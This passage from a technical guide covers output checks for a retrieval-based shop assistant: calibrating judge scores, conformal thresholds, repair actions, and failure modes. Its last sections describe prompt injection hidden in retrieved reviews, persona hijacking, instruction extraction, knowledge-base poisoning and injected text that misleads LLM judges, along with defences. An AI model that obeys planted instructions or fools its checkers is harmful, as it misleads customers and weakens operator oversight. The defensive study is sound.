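| jev | 79.4% | 14.4% | 103 | 1,368 | 22% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94.1% | 28.8% | 30 | 2,736 | 15% |

GPT-6 Sol catches 128 more violations than Perplexity Decider but flags 2,432 more acceptable responses, or 19 for each extra violation caught. It is the better choice only if a miss costs more than 19 times as much as a false positive. If a false positive costs $2 and a miss costs $38, the two judges' mistakes cost the same in total. Part of the difference may come from using the same 0.5 cut-off for both, in which case adjusting each judge's threshold would bring their results closer. RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors, so some of GPT-6 Sol's false positives are probably correct flags.

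Kim and colleagues add that the right balance depends on how many flags reviewers can handle. If the shop's staff can check only 300 flags a day and the cost rule produces 1,065, most flags will wait unread. The shop then has to hire more reviewers or raise the threshold until the staff can check every flag.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The cost rule works only if p is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 20% of the responses a checker scores at 0.20 are violations, and likewise for other scores. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, responses that one method scored between 0.05 and 0.20 had actual hallucination rates of 39% to 69%. A filter with a threshold of 0.25 would have passed all of them. An entailment model in the same benchmark gave 74% of its scores between 0.9 and 1.0, largely regardless of whether the response was sound.

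Expected calibration error measures this problem. Responses are grouped by score, and the error is the average gap between each group's mean score and its actual share of violations, weighted by group size. The best-calibrated method in *HalluScan* had an error of 0.083 after a correction to its scores, compared with 0.372 for the method with the misleading low scores.

A checker can rank responses well, or raise few false alarms, and still be poorly calibrated. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the lowest false-positive rates in the test of reference checkers, but its calibration error was 0.297, compared with 0.041 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) notes that LLM judges tend to be overconfident. Liu and colleagues found overconfidence in the decision models too, though less than in the GPT-6 models.

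The operator can often correct the scores with a few labelled examples. Temperature scaling converts a score to log-odds, divides by a number T fitted on those examples, and converts the result back. With T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another, so it can also shift all the scores up or down.

These examples should come from the operator's own application. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) fitted corrections for judges on one task and applied them to another, across eight tasks including mathematics, summarisation and coding. Platt scaling fitted on a different task did harm in 34% of cases, while temperature scaling fitted on only 16 examples from the new task did harm in 9%. Some of this gap may come from the method, because temperature scaling fits only one number, and most of the judges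 were small open models. Even so, the result suggests that a few labelled examples from the new task are more useful than a careful correction fitted on a different one.

If only the base rate differs between the test data and the application, the operator can correct for it by multiplying each response's odds of being a violation by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. On a test set where half the responses are violations, a calibrated score of 0.5 means even odds. On the shop's traffic, where the base-rate odds are 1 to 19, the same score means a 5% probability of a violation. By this calculation, the threshold of 0.377 that Goswami and Kurra chose for summaries corresponds to a probability of about 3%. Under the cost rule, this threshold suits an operator for whom a miss costs about 31 times as much as a false positive, although they chose it without considering costs.

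Adjusting the threshold has little effect if a judge uses only a few distinct scores. For seven of the eight language models that Kim and colleagues examined, the best threshold improved F1 by less than 0.35 percentage points over the default of 0.5. Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. On a sample of 150 references, a shorter prompt reduced GPT-5.1's false-positive rate from 58% to 21%, but also reduced its recall from 91% to 72%.

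### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold with a statistical guarantee and does not require calibrated scores. Sinha used it to guarantee recall. To catch at least 95% of violations, the shop could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 responses that people have confirmed to be violations.
2. Score them with the checker and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
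3. Set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score and flag any new response that scores at least as high.

The reasoning is simple. If a new violation comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest five places, which has a probability of 5%. With n violations and an allowed miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1)α rounded down. (Sinha rounds up, which can miss the target by a fraction of a percentage point.)

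The guarantee is an average over all violations, so the filter could miss nearly every false claim about gift cards and still meet the target if such claims are rare. The guarantee also doesn't limit false positives, because a filter that flagged 95% of responses at random would also catch 95% of violations.

A threshold can't reliably separate false answers from faithful ones when their scores overlap. In Sinha's test with answers swapped between questions, the false answers scored high enough to set the threshold at 0.474, and no faithful answer reached it. On HaluEval, some false answers scored so low that the threshold had to drop to 0.060, and the filter flagged every faithful answer. Even with the recall target lowered to 80%, it still flagged 90% of them. The procedure for setting the threshold worked as designed in every case, and the failure on HaluEval came from the underlying scores.

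The shop can also use the method in reverse, with 99 acceptable responses. If it flags only new responses that score above the fifth-highest of these, the expected false-positive rate is at most 5%. This version doesn't guarantee any level of recall, but it is often more practical because acceptable responses are much easier to collect.

Another version guarantees, with a chosen probability, that every claim left in a response is factual. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this version, which removes claims with low support scores. Suppose the checker gives the shop's four claims support scores of 0.95 for returning the kettle, 0.90 for the refund to the card, 0.70 for the 48 hours and 0.40 for gift cards. A claim must score above the threshold to stay, so a threshold of 0.70 removes both unsupported claims. But the threshold has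 to remove every false claim from nearly all the calibration responses. If too many of them contain a false claim that scores 0.97, the threshold rises to that level and the filter deletes all four of the shop's claims. The guarantee still holds because an empty response counts as factual.

The guarantee also fails if the calibration data differ from the responses in use. When the team calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's responses, the share of fully factual responses could fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. When they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, the share dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought it back up, but left many more responses empty. An operator that updates its model would therefore have to recalibrate the filter.

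*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) limits the overall error rate on the items a judge decides for itself. When the judge is uncertain, it searches the web for more evidence, and if it is still uncertain, the item goes to a person. A limit on the overall error rate can be a weak guarantee when violations are rare. At a base rate of 5%, a judge that accepts every response has an error rate of only 5% but catches no violations.

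### Testing on live traffic

Even after careful conversion, published rates describe someone else's responses. The shop can measure its own rates by running the filter in shadow mode, in which the filter scores live responses and records what it would have flagged but doesn't change what customers receive. If the shop already has a filter, it keeps that one active during the test.

Reviewers then label a random sample of the flagged responses and another of the unflagged ones, without seeing the filter's verdicts. Suppose the filter flags 1,065 of 10,000 responses. Reviewers label 200 of the flagged responses and find 75 real violations, a precision of 37.5% with a 95% margin of about seven points. They also label 400 of the 8,935 unflagged responses and find four violations, which suggests about 89 misses in total. Because they found so few, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 24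 to 227. Recall could therefore be as low as 64% or as high as 94%, even if the estimate of violations caught were exact. The shop can narrow this range by labelling more of the unflagged responses that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, and weighting the results to match.

The share of responses that the filter flags is a poor estimate of the base rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns about this bias and corrects for it by measuring a judge's error rates on examples that people have also labelled. With a recall R and a false-positive rate F, the usual correction is

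b = (share flagged − F) ÷ (R − F).

In the first table, the filter flags 10.65% of responses, and the correction gives (0.1065 − 0.07) ÷ (0.80 − 0.07), or 5%. Without the correction, the shop would think its assistant made unsupported claims more than twice as often as it does.

If reviewers find no false positives among n acceptable responses, the shop can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3 ÷ n. If the true rate is F, the chance of finding none is (1 − F)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when F is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A clean sample of 30 responses therefore rules out only rates above roughly 10%. A clean sample of 300 rules out rates above roughly 1%, which for a shop that sends 10,000 replies a day could still mean 95 false flags daily.

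The 3 ÷ n bound assumes independent responses, so 300 replies from 30 conversations provide less evidence than 300 from separate conversations. The shop must also choose the threshold before testing it on the sample, because finding no false positives proves very little if the shop adjusted the threshold until they disappeared.

The shop should repeat the test regularly, even if it has changed nothing itself. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the same references in May and September 2026, with the same model name, prompt and settings. Its false-positive rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, which they attribute to changes in the hosted service. New material can have a larger effect. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of references to papers from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, many of which could not have been in its training data. A judge given the shop's documents should depend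 less on memory, but a new product or policy is still a good reason to test again.

### Who receives the false alarms

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups of references. Kim and colleagues compared the rates for references to papers from five machine learning and AI conferences, averaged over eighteen checkers. The rate was 44% for ICML, 36% for ICLR, 32% for NeurIPS, 13% for AAAI and 9% for CVPR. The likely reason is missing DOIs, since none of the genuine ICML, ICLR or NeurIPS references in this data had one, while every AAAI and CVPR reference did. The rate was highest for very recent papers. The data included 35 real preprints from February 2026, and fifteen of the eighteen checkers flagged every one they judged.

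An author who cites mostly new work or ICML papers is therefore much more likely to face a false accusation than one who cites older CVPR papers. The gap between conferences also depends on the checker. The highest and lowest rates were 1.3 percentage points apart for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 94 points apart for a language model that looked references up in databases.

The same could happen at the shop. If a tenth of its replies are in German and the filter wrongly flags 40% of the acceptable German replies but only 3.3% of the acceptable English ones, the overall false positive rate is still 7%. The shadow test should include enough replies in each language and about each type of product to reveal such gaps.

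Kim and colleagues advise against rejecting papers automatically. When 2% of references are bad, even the better language models in their test catch only one bad reference for every six to ten flags. The researchers recommend that a person decide each case and that every flag list the databases searched and what each returned. An author should also be able to clear a flag by supplying a working identifier. The shop's customers can't appeal in the same way because they never see the replies the filter blocks, so the shop has to sample those replies to find the ones blocked by mistake.

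## What to do with a flagged response

The operator can repair a flagged response, add a warning, pass it to a person or let it through. The right choice depends on the fault and on how long the customer can wait. Blocking every flagged response would be simple but wasteful, because most of them also contain correct statements, and at the shop's rates five of every eight flags are wrong.

### What the customer would read

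Suppose the filter flags the 48-hour refund in the shop's first reply as not mentioned and the gift-card sentence as contradicted. If each action works as intended, the customer receives the following text.

| Action | Text delivered |
|---|---|
| Block | Sorry, I can't answer that. Please see our returns page or contact our staff. |
| Regenerate | You have 30 days from delivery to return the kettle, and the refund goes to your original card. You cannot return gift cards. |
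| Delete | You can return the kettle within 30 days of delivery. We will refund your card. |
| Correct | You can return the kettle within 30 days of delivery. We will refund your card. You cannot return gift cards. |
| Warn | The original reply, followed by: We could not confirm the refund time or the gift-card rule. Please check our returns page. |
| Send to a person | A colleague will check the answer and reply to you. |
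| Log only | The original reply, unchanged. |

Blocking suits a reply that is unacceptable as a whole, such as the one that calls the customer "genius", though blocking that reply would also withhold a correct answer about the kettle. Someone should check the preset message that replaces a blocked reply too, because "a colleague will reply within the hour" would be another unsupported promise.

Regenerating suits errors that the model makes only occasionally. The choice between deleting and correcting depends on the verdict. The knowledge base has no refund time to replace "48 hours", so the filter can only delete those words. It has a rule about gift cards, so the filter can correct the sentence about them instead of deleting it and leaving half the question unanswered.

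A warning suits readers who can check the answer themselves, such as staff who use the assistant to draft replies. It is a poor choice when the shop's own documents contradict a claim, because the shop would still be sending that claim to a customer. Human review suits replies where a mistake would be costly and the customer can wait. Logging alone is enough for a reply that is slightly too long.

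*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three kinds of repair on 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged. A checker scored every claim, and the system deleted each failed claim, replaced it with text from the source, or had a small model rewrite it. If a rewrite failed a further check, the system tried source text, and if that failed too, it deleted the claim. Three language models then judged the results. The table gives the verdicts of Llama 3.1 70B, which comes from a different family than the checker.

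| Repair | Text kept | Answers still judged to contain unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91% |
| Delete | 64% | 65% |
| Replace with source text | 75% | 69% |
| Rewrite | 80% | 71% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in this order, but the percentages mean little because, before any repair, Llama also flagged 78% of the answers that RAGTruth's annotators had marked as clean. Deletion also has a built-in advantage because a shorter answer gives a judge less to flag. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations* did not measure whether the repaired answers were still useful, and some were not. In one, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a source sentence about its confusing menu, which was supported but irrelevant.

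The system also edited 83.5% of the answers that the annotators marked as clean. Some of these edits may have removed errors that the annotators missed, but many were probably unnecessary, because the checker's precision against the human labels was only 40%.

### A second look before acting

Having another model check each flag first can prevent unnecessary edits. Ren (2026) used this approach in *MAM-AI* to audit a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. Three language models, each with three prompts, answered the same 2,989 questions using guideline passages already judged relevant. Lynx-70B, a model built to detect hallucinations, then passed or failed every answer. Ren describes it as catching almost everything, but with a precision of only 0.36 to 0.57, because it also failed incomplete answers and refusals.

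GPT-5 reread every failed answer and sorted the failures into contradictions, unsupported additions, omissions, refusals and unclear cases. Only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as errors. For the assistant's model and prompt, this left 99 errors and excluded 26 omissions and 7 refusals. With the same prompt, another model of similar size had 193 errors and 103 refusals.

The two checkers audited collected answers. The assistant runs offline on an Android device without either checker, so their verdicts never changed what a nurse saw.

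A second check of flagged responses can only remove flags, so it can't catch errors that the first detector missed. GPT-5 checked samples of the answers that Lynx had passed, and its findings raised the estimated share of unfaithful answers to between 19% and 96%, compared with 1% to 7% in the main count. Ren gives these estimates little weight because the samples were small and long answers often added sound medical detail that was missing from the passages. But a filter that enforces faithfulness to its documents would count such detail as unsupported, so by that standard Lynx may have missed many unfaithful answers.

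In one study of cardiology answers, acting on a flag only when a second model agreed would have raised precision from 47% to 61%, but lost 18% of the real errors the checker had flagged. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, audited all 606 flags from the checker's first pass and counted 284 as real errors. The second model, GPT-5.4, was shown the same passages and agreed with 234 of those 284 flags and with 149 of the other 322.

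At these rates, requiring a second model to confirm each flag would cut the shop's false positives from 665 to about 308, but it would also cut the violations caught from 400 to about 330. If a false positive costs $2 and a miss costs $38, the added misses would cost more than the avoided false positives would save. The shop could instead use the second model's result to choose an action, such as correcting a reply automatically when both models flag it and sending it to a person when only one does.

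A second review of a flagged response is more promising when it checks for something different from the first, as in Ren's audit, where GPT-5 classified each flag by type of failure. The shop should still not dismiss every flag on a refusal, because a refusal can itself be false.

### Automatic correction

Microsoft sells a correction feature as part of its Azure AI Content Safety service. A post on the company's blog by katelynrothney (2024), *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations*, describes how it works:

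1. The detector finds a sentence that the source documents do not support, and this triggers a new request to a language model.
2. The model compares the sentence with the documents.
3. If nothing in the sentence relates to the documents, the system may remove it. Otherwise the model rewrites the sentence to agree with them.
4. The application receives the corrected text before the user sees the original.

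An example in Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* documentation shows how a correction can introduce a new problem. The response gives an interest rate of 5%, but the source says the rate was 4.5% as of July 2024. The corrected text is "The interest rate is 4.5%." This fixes the number but omits the date, so a reader would take an old rate for the current one. Microsoft advises operators to keep their sources up to date. It still labels the feature a preview and supports only English. Neither the post nor the documentation gives an error rate for the corrections.

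Masimov and colleagues measured the damage that correction can do. In their system, GPT-5.4 answers a cardiology question from memory, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini splits the answer into claims and checks each against five guideline passages. GPT-5.4 then rewrites the answer to address the objections, and GPT-4.1-mini checks the new version. This repeats for up to three rounds. No objections remained at the end in 85% to 95% of cases, depending on how the system searched the guidelines.

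After 1,920 runs, the final answers contained 49 real errors that the checker was still flagging. Correction had introduced 17 of them, or 35%. Much of the harm began when the checker rejected correct claims. It rejected 75 of them, counting repeated flags on the same claim once, and rewriting turned 15 of these into errors and weakened another 17. Correction also fixed 38 of the 59 claims that really were wrong.

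The team reports that only 1.7% of final answers contained a real error, but this figure leaves out errors the checker accepted. A physician who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts found five mistakes. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the team estimates that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 of 14,274. The true number could plausibly be between about 100 and 960.

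Writing a fresh answer may be safer than editing a faulty one. In *Return or Revise?*, Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model answer 25,870 general-knowledge questions from memory and then revise its answers using retrieved passages. Revision corrected 9% to 13% of the answers but made about 3% wrong, or roughly one in fifteen of those that had been correct. In one case, the model first correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife. The top passage confirmed this, but the model switched to Anne of Cleves, whom the same passage mentioned.

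Kashani Motlagh and colleagues also trained programs to choose between the first answer and an alternative. The programs did about two percentage points better when the alternative was a new answer, written from the passages without access to the first, than when it was a revision. With another small model, the gap was about four points. The shop's assistant has the passages from the start, so it would probably gain less from writing a new answer.

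### Checking again and limiting retries

A correction can add errors, so the filter has to check the new text before sending it. Mulakkayala and colleagues checked every proposed rewrite for numbers, dates and names absent from the source, then ran the claim checker again on the rewrite. Of 1,686 proposed rewrites, 913 passed.

A response needs a new check even after a deletion, because removing words can make a true statement false. For example, if the filter wrongly flags and removes "except gift cards" from the true statement "You can return anything except gift cards", the reply will falsely imply that gift cards can be returned.

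Retries need a limit because each one gives a wrong answer another chance to slip through. Suppose a question confuses the model so badly that nine attempts in ten are wrong. The filter catches 80% of wrong replies and wrongly flags 7% of right ones, as before. On a single attempt,

- the customer receives a wrong reply with probability 0.9 × 0.20 = 18%;
- the customer receives a right reply with probability 0.1 × 0.93 = 9.3%;
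- the filter flags the reply in the remaining 72.7% of cases.

If the shop regenerates until something passes, every customer eventually gets an answer, and the chance that it is wrong is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.093), or 66%. With one retry followed by a fixed message, the chance of receiving a wrong answer is 31%. (The calculation assumes that attempts are independent.)

Existing systems set different limits on how many times the model can retry a flagged response. *KG-Guard* (2026), which checks answers drawn from a graph of facts, tells the model which items were flagged and allows up to five rounds. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes a scientific facility's assistant, which allows two. In a test of different limits, nearly all the benefit came in the first round, and later rounds changed the answers without making them better supported. That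 result would justify a limit of one. One retry also seems right for the shop, where a customer is waiting in a chat window. If the retry fails, the next step would be to send a fixed message or bring in a person.

### Rewriting for style

Rewriting a reply to fix its style can change its facts. Suppose the style filter flags an accurate reply as too stiff, and a model changes "You can return the kettle within 30 days of delivery" to "No worries, just pop it back within a month!" A month can have 31 days, and the starting date is now missing. A claim check run only before the rewrite would miss both changes.

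The claim check should therefore run last, on the exact text the customer will receive. Doan and colleagues mask numbers and quotations during the rewrite, which prevents some of these changes but would not protect the words "of delivery".

Correcting a claim can in turn spoil the style, for example by adding a sentence of legal language from the returns policy. The filter can then measure the style again without changing the reply, but any further rewrite needs another claim check. To stop the two filters from undoing each other's work, the shop can count both kinds of rewrite towards the same limit. When the reply reaches that limit, the shop should send it if it is accurate and merely stiff, and block it if it is insulting.

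### Checking the whole response or streaming it

Many chat applications stream a reply, showing the words as the model writes them, which leaves little time to check them. Guard, the filter for the Polish PLLuM models, has two modes. In synchronous mode, as Kocoń and colleagues explain, it waits for the whole response and runs all its checks. If one fails, Guard can have the model repair the response and then check the new version before sending it, or it can send a fixed text instead.

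In streaming mode, Guard holds back each sentence until it is complete and releases it if it passes the check. At the first violation, it stops the reply and sends a refusal. It doesn't attempt a correction, because the user may already have read the earlier sentences. With a claim checker attached, the shop's customer would read "You can return the kettle within 30 days of delivery", then a refusal in place of the 48-hour promise, and nothing about gift cards.

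Checking each sentence separately can also block a good reply. "You can return anything within 30 days" is false on its own, but the next sentence might be "The only exception is gift cards." A filter that checks the whole reply can consider both sentences together. It can also measure total length and detect when the reply never mentions gift cards.

Streaming a reply one sentence at a time helps only if the checker is fast. If the reply takes six seconds to write and each check takes half a second, the customer might see the first sentence after about two and a half seconds instead of six and a half. *Hallucination Detection*, OpenAI's documentation for a check that searches an operator's documents, reports a median time of about 7 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini and 34 seconds with GPT-5. The slowest 5% of checks with GPT-5 take nearly nine minutes or more. These are older models, but a check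 that slow would cancel the benefit of streaming.

An application can replace a wrong sentence that is already on the screen if its developers have built in a way to do so. It should mark the change with a visible note, such as "Correction: you cannot return gift cards," because the customer may already have read the first version. If the customer has left the chat, the shop can send the correction by email. The shop may also have to honour the original promise, as the Air Canada case suggests, so the log should record what the customer saw and when.

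### When the checker fails

A checker can time out, lose its connection to the documents or return output the application cannot read. The filter then either delivers the response anyway, which is called failing open, or withholds it, which is called failing closed.

OpenAI's check handles different failures differently. If the model returns malformed output, the check reports "not flagged" with a confidence of zero and puts an error message in a separate field. The documentation calls this a safe default. It keeps the service running, but an application that reads only the verdict will send the response as though it had passed. If the identifier for the document store is missing or invalid, the check raises an error instead, and what the customer receives depends on how the application handles that error.

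The filter should have three possible results: passed, flagged and not checked. Many filter failures are brief, so it makes sense to retry the check once before deciding what to do with an unchecked response.

Suppose 1% of checks still fail, which leaves 100 of the shop's 10,000 replies unchecked. At a base rate of 5%, failing open would deliver about five violations, and failing closed would withhold about 95 good replies. A miss costs $38 and a false positive costs $2, so either choice would cost $190, and the shop should decide by the type of reply. It can fail open on style and on simple questions such as where to find the size guide. It should fail closed on prices, refunds and deadlines, where a miss costs more than average.

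During a long outage, failing closed could block most of the assistant's replies. The shop can prepare by keeping a set of approved answers to common questions, which need no claim check as long as the policies behind them haven't changed. It should also set an alert on the share of unchecked replies, because a filter that fails open flags nothing, and staff could mistake that for replies having no problems.

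## What output checks catch and miss under attack

Most of the errors described so far are accidents, but an attacker can also cause errors on purpose by typing instructions into the chat or planting text in a document that the application retrieves. An output filter can catch such an attack only if the attack changes the response in a way that the filter's checks measure.

### Traces in the response

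Suppose someone hides an instruction in a product review, and the shop's search fetches the review along with the returns rules. If the model ignores the instruction, the reply is normal and the filter should pass it. *DriftNet* (2026), which looks for prompt injection in the actions of AI agents, likewise counts an agent as compromised only if it complies. In tests, its detector flagged none of the runs in which the attack failed.

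If the model obeys, the trace depends on what the instruction asks for.

| What the reply does | Trace | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Promises a free gift with every return | A claim absent from the knowledge base | Claim checker |
| Insults the customer | A change of tone | Style filter |
| Recites the assistant's standing instructions | Text that closely matches them | Similarity rule |
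| Leaves out the gift-card exclusion | None in any single sentence | Completeness check |
| Refuses to answer | No unsupported claim | Monitoring of the refusal rate |
| Repeats a false rule planted in the knowledge base | None | Controls on the knowledge base |

An instruction not to mention exclusions could produce a polite reply that makes only supported claims but still leads the customer to think she can return her gift card. A judge using a prompt from *Reasoning's Razor* would pass this reply, because the prompt defines an incomplete answer as faithful if the context supports what the answer does say. To catch the omission, a judge would need the question and the relevant rules, and would have to decide whether the reply leaves out anything that changes what the customer should do.

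Claim checkers miss refusals for a similar reason. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that a model that refuses every question gets a perfect faithfulness score because it never asserts anything false.

A sudden change of style is only weak evidence of compromise. Replies also change style for legitimate reasons, and an attacker who wants people to believe a false promise has good reason to keep the shop's usual tone.

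### A layered framework with an output stage

Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, use change of style as one signal among several. Their customer-support chatbot has three stages of defence. One screens the user's message, another labels each passage in the prompt by its source and tells the model to take orders only from the operator, and the last reads the response. This output stage has two parts:

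- **Rules** block a response that closely resembles the standing instructions, contains phrases typical of a hijacked assistant, or scores high for harmful content. If the input stage found the user's message suspicious, the response goes to a person.
- **A similarity test** compares the response's embedding with that of a reference response written in the intended persona. If the cosine distance exceeds 0.40, the response goes to a person. The test does not block it outright, because legitimate replies vary too.

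The team ran 284 attacks against chatbots built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. With no defence, 71.4% of the attacks succeeded. The output stage alone reduced this to 38.6% and wrongly stopped 6.7% of harmless queries. Adding it to the other two stages cut the success rate from 31.5% to 11.3%. The output stage typically took 29 milliseconds.

These figures probably overstate what the output stage contributes, because some of its tests were also used to score the attacks. An attempt to extract the standing instructions counted as successful if the response's similarity to them was at least 0.85, the same threshold the stage uses to block responses. The team also used the stage's harmful-content classifier, Llama Guard 2, to determine whether an attack had produced harmful content. For these two goals, the stage was bound to stop nearly everything the team would have counted as a success.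 To determine whether an attack had made the model abandon its persona, the team used a separate judge, GPT-4o. That is a fairer test, but the averages combine all three goals.

Of the 32 attacks that got past all three stages, seven changed the persona too little to reach the similarity test's threshold. The test uses a general-purpose encoder, so it might respond mainly to topic and miss a rude reply about returns. Nothing in the framework compares claims with the knowledge base, so a polite promise of a refund within 48 hours would pass even if the knowledge base didn't support it.

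### Knowledge poisoning

A claim checker would normally catch that promise, but not if an attacker has planted the same promise in the shop's documents. This attack, called knowledge poisoning, is the largest topic in the RAG security research that *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews.

Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, define it formally. Let D be the original knowledge base and D_poi the set of planted documents. The poisoned knowledge base is then

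D′ = D ∪ D_poi.

Let R(q*; D′) be the passages that the search returns for a target question q*. The attack succeeds if

R(q*; D′) ∩ D_poi ≠ ∅,

meaning that at least one planted document is among them.

In the shop's case, D contains the three genuine rules. Suppose D_poi is a single page titled "Refund policy", stating that the shop pays every refund within 48 hours. A customer asks how soon she will get her money back. The search returns the planted page, so the attack succeeds under the definition. The assistant answers "within 48 hours", and the claim checker finds support for that answer in the planted page.

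The correct verdict on this claim is "not mentioned" when it is checked against D and "supported" when it is checked against D′. A checker that passes the claim against D′ is therefore correct, and a more accurate one would pass it with more confidence.

The definition is too broad because it counts an attack as successful once the search returns a planted document, even if the model ignores it. Mu and colleagues also require the planted text to influence the answer. The definition is also too narrow because it covers only added documents, so it leaves out an attacker who changes "30 days" to "90 days" on the shop's real returns page.

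Such edits are particularly hard to detect. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, altered some of the documents behind a set of general-knowledge questions and tried to detect the cases affected. Comparing the answers with the retrieved documents, using an entailment model, caught none of the 15 poisoned cases in the main run. (Some of those answers may have been correct, because the team counted a case as poisoned whenever its source document had been altered, whether or not the model repeated the falsehood.)

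The full system also checks the documents for suspicious wording and for conflicts with one another. It caught all 15 cases in which the altered document contained an overt instruction, but none of the 15 in which only a name or number had changed. With so few cases, the true detection rate for changed names and numbers could be as high as 20%. On a collection of 40 secure-coding rules, which is closer in size to a shop's policies, the system caught seven of 12 such changes, but 17 of its 24 flags were wrong.

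### Protecting the knowledge base

A response based on a poisoned document may look perfect, so most of the protection has to come from outside the output filter. The operator should start by checking who can write to the knowledge base. Ahmed and colleagues list ordinary ways outsiders can do this, including product reviews, support tickets and web pages that the application indexes. The shop may want its assistant to use reviews when a customer asks whether a kettle is noisy, but the claim checker should never accept a review as evidence about refunds.

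To enforce that rule, the shop needs provenance, a record of where each passage came from, who approved it and when it last changed. The checker can then require any claim about prices, refunds or deadlines to rest on a page that authorised staff have approved. The planted refund page would fail this test because nobody approved it. An edited version of the real returns page would also fail, if any change cancels the earlier approval. Provenance does not help if the attacker has taken over an approver's account.

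Comparing independent sources is another defence. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, split the work among several language-model agents so that the one writing the answer never reads the retrieved documents. One agent reduces each document to short factual claims, and an auditor gives each claim c a risk score:

risk(c) = I(c) × (1 − S(c)).

Here I(c) measures how much the answer changes without the claim, and S(c) is the share of other documents' claims on the same subject that agree with it. The auditor rejects any claim with a risk above 0.65. Another agent decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question, and the last agent writes a reply only after that decision.

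Across five collections of questions, the share of replies that endorsed the planted claim fell from 27.5% with ordinary RAG to 2.1% with the system. When nothing had been planted, the system answered only 60% of questions. It answered about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with about 53% for ordinary RAG, so ordinary RAG would have answered most of the declined questions wrongly. The protection was unstable on one collection, where the share of replies endorsing the planted claim was 2% with one random sample of questions and 26.5% with another.

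Agreement between documents is useful only if different people wrote them. When the team planted several documents that confirmed one another, 70.3% of the false claims passed the audit. The shop has the opposite problem, because each of its rules appears only once. If the planted 48-hour claim has an influence of 0.9 and no other document agrees with it, its risk is 0.9 and the auditor rejects it. But the genuine 30-day rule could get the same score for the same reason. To tell the two apart, the shop would have to compare its pages with something outside the knowledge base, such as the payment system's record of how long refunds take.

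### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Some planted text will get through, and then the shop needs to find it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system called RAGForensics that starts from a user's complaint:

1. The user reports a question and the wrong answer to it.
2. The system retrieves the passages closest to the question, five in the tests.
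3. A language model reads each passage and decides whether it would lead to the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
4. The system sets aside the passages that would, retrieves others in their place, and repeats the process until it has five that would not.

If a customer complains that her refund did not arrive within 48 hours, the system should set aside the planted page and keep the three real rules. The shop can then ask the question again using only those rules. If the assistant still promises 48 hours, the error probably came from the model.

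The team tested three kinds of attack on three collections of questions, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. RAGForensics classified at least 97.4% of the texts correctly, flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine ones as planted and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones. It also remained accurate against two attacks that the team designed to evade it.

The system identifies text that leads to a wrong answer, whether or not an attacker planted it. It would also flag last year's returns policy if someone had forgotten to delete it. Finding outdated pages is useful, but a person should check each suspect page before removing it. The process can start only when somebody notices an error, and a customer who is told that her refund will come within 48 hours has no reason to complain until the third day. The shop should therefore log which passages the model received for each reply, so that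 staff can find every other customer who got an answer based on the same page.

RAGForensics did much worse on attacks that make an assistant refuse to answer. In *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), much the same team tested it on four such attacks, and it missed 54% to 87% of the planted texts on two sets of questions. According to the researchers, instructions inside the planted texts misled the language model examining them.

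Their replacement, RAGOrigin, gives each passage the average of three scores instead of using a language model's verdict. The scores measure how similar the passage is to the question, how well it predicts the question, and how probable it makes the wrong answer. RAGOrigin then sorts the passages into two groups and treats the higher-scoring group as planted. On the same two collections, it missed almost no planted text and wrongly flagged at most 3% of genuine passages. However, the sorting always produces a suspect group, so the shop would need separate evidence that anyone had planted something.

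### Attacks on the checker

The failure of RAGForensics illustrates a problem for any LLM judge, which has to read the response and the reference text even though either may contain words meant to influence its verdict. Instructing the judge to be suspicious helps only partly. When Yu, Xing and colleagues told a model to look for contradictions between documents before answering, the share of replies endorsing a planted claim fell from 34% to 24%. In the remaining cases, the model's reasoning mentioned the contradictions, but its reply still endorsed the claim.

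The shop can limit the damage by giving the judge one short claim and one approved passage at a time and accepting only a fixed set of verdicts. It can also run a number lookup or an entailment model alongside the judge. These checks do not follow instructions, although an attacker may find other ways to fool them.

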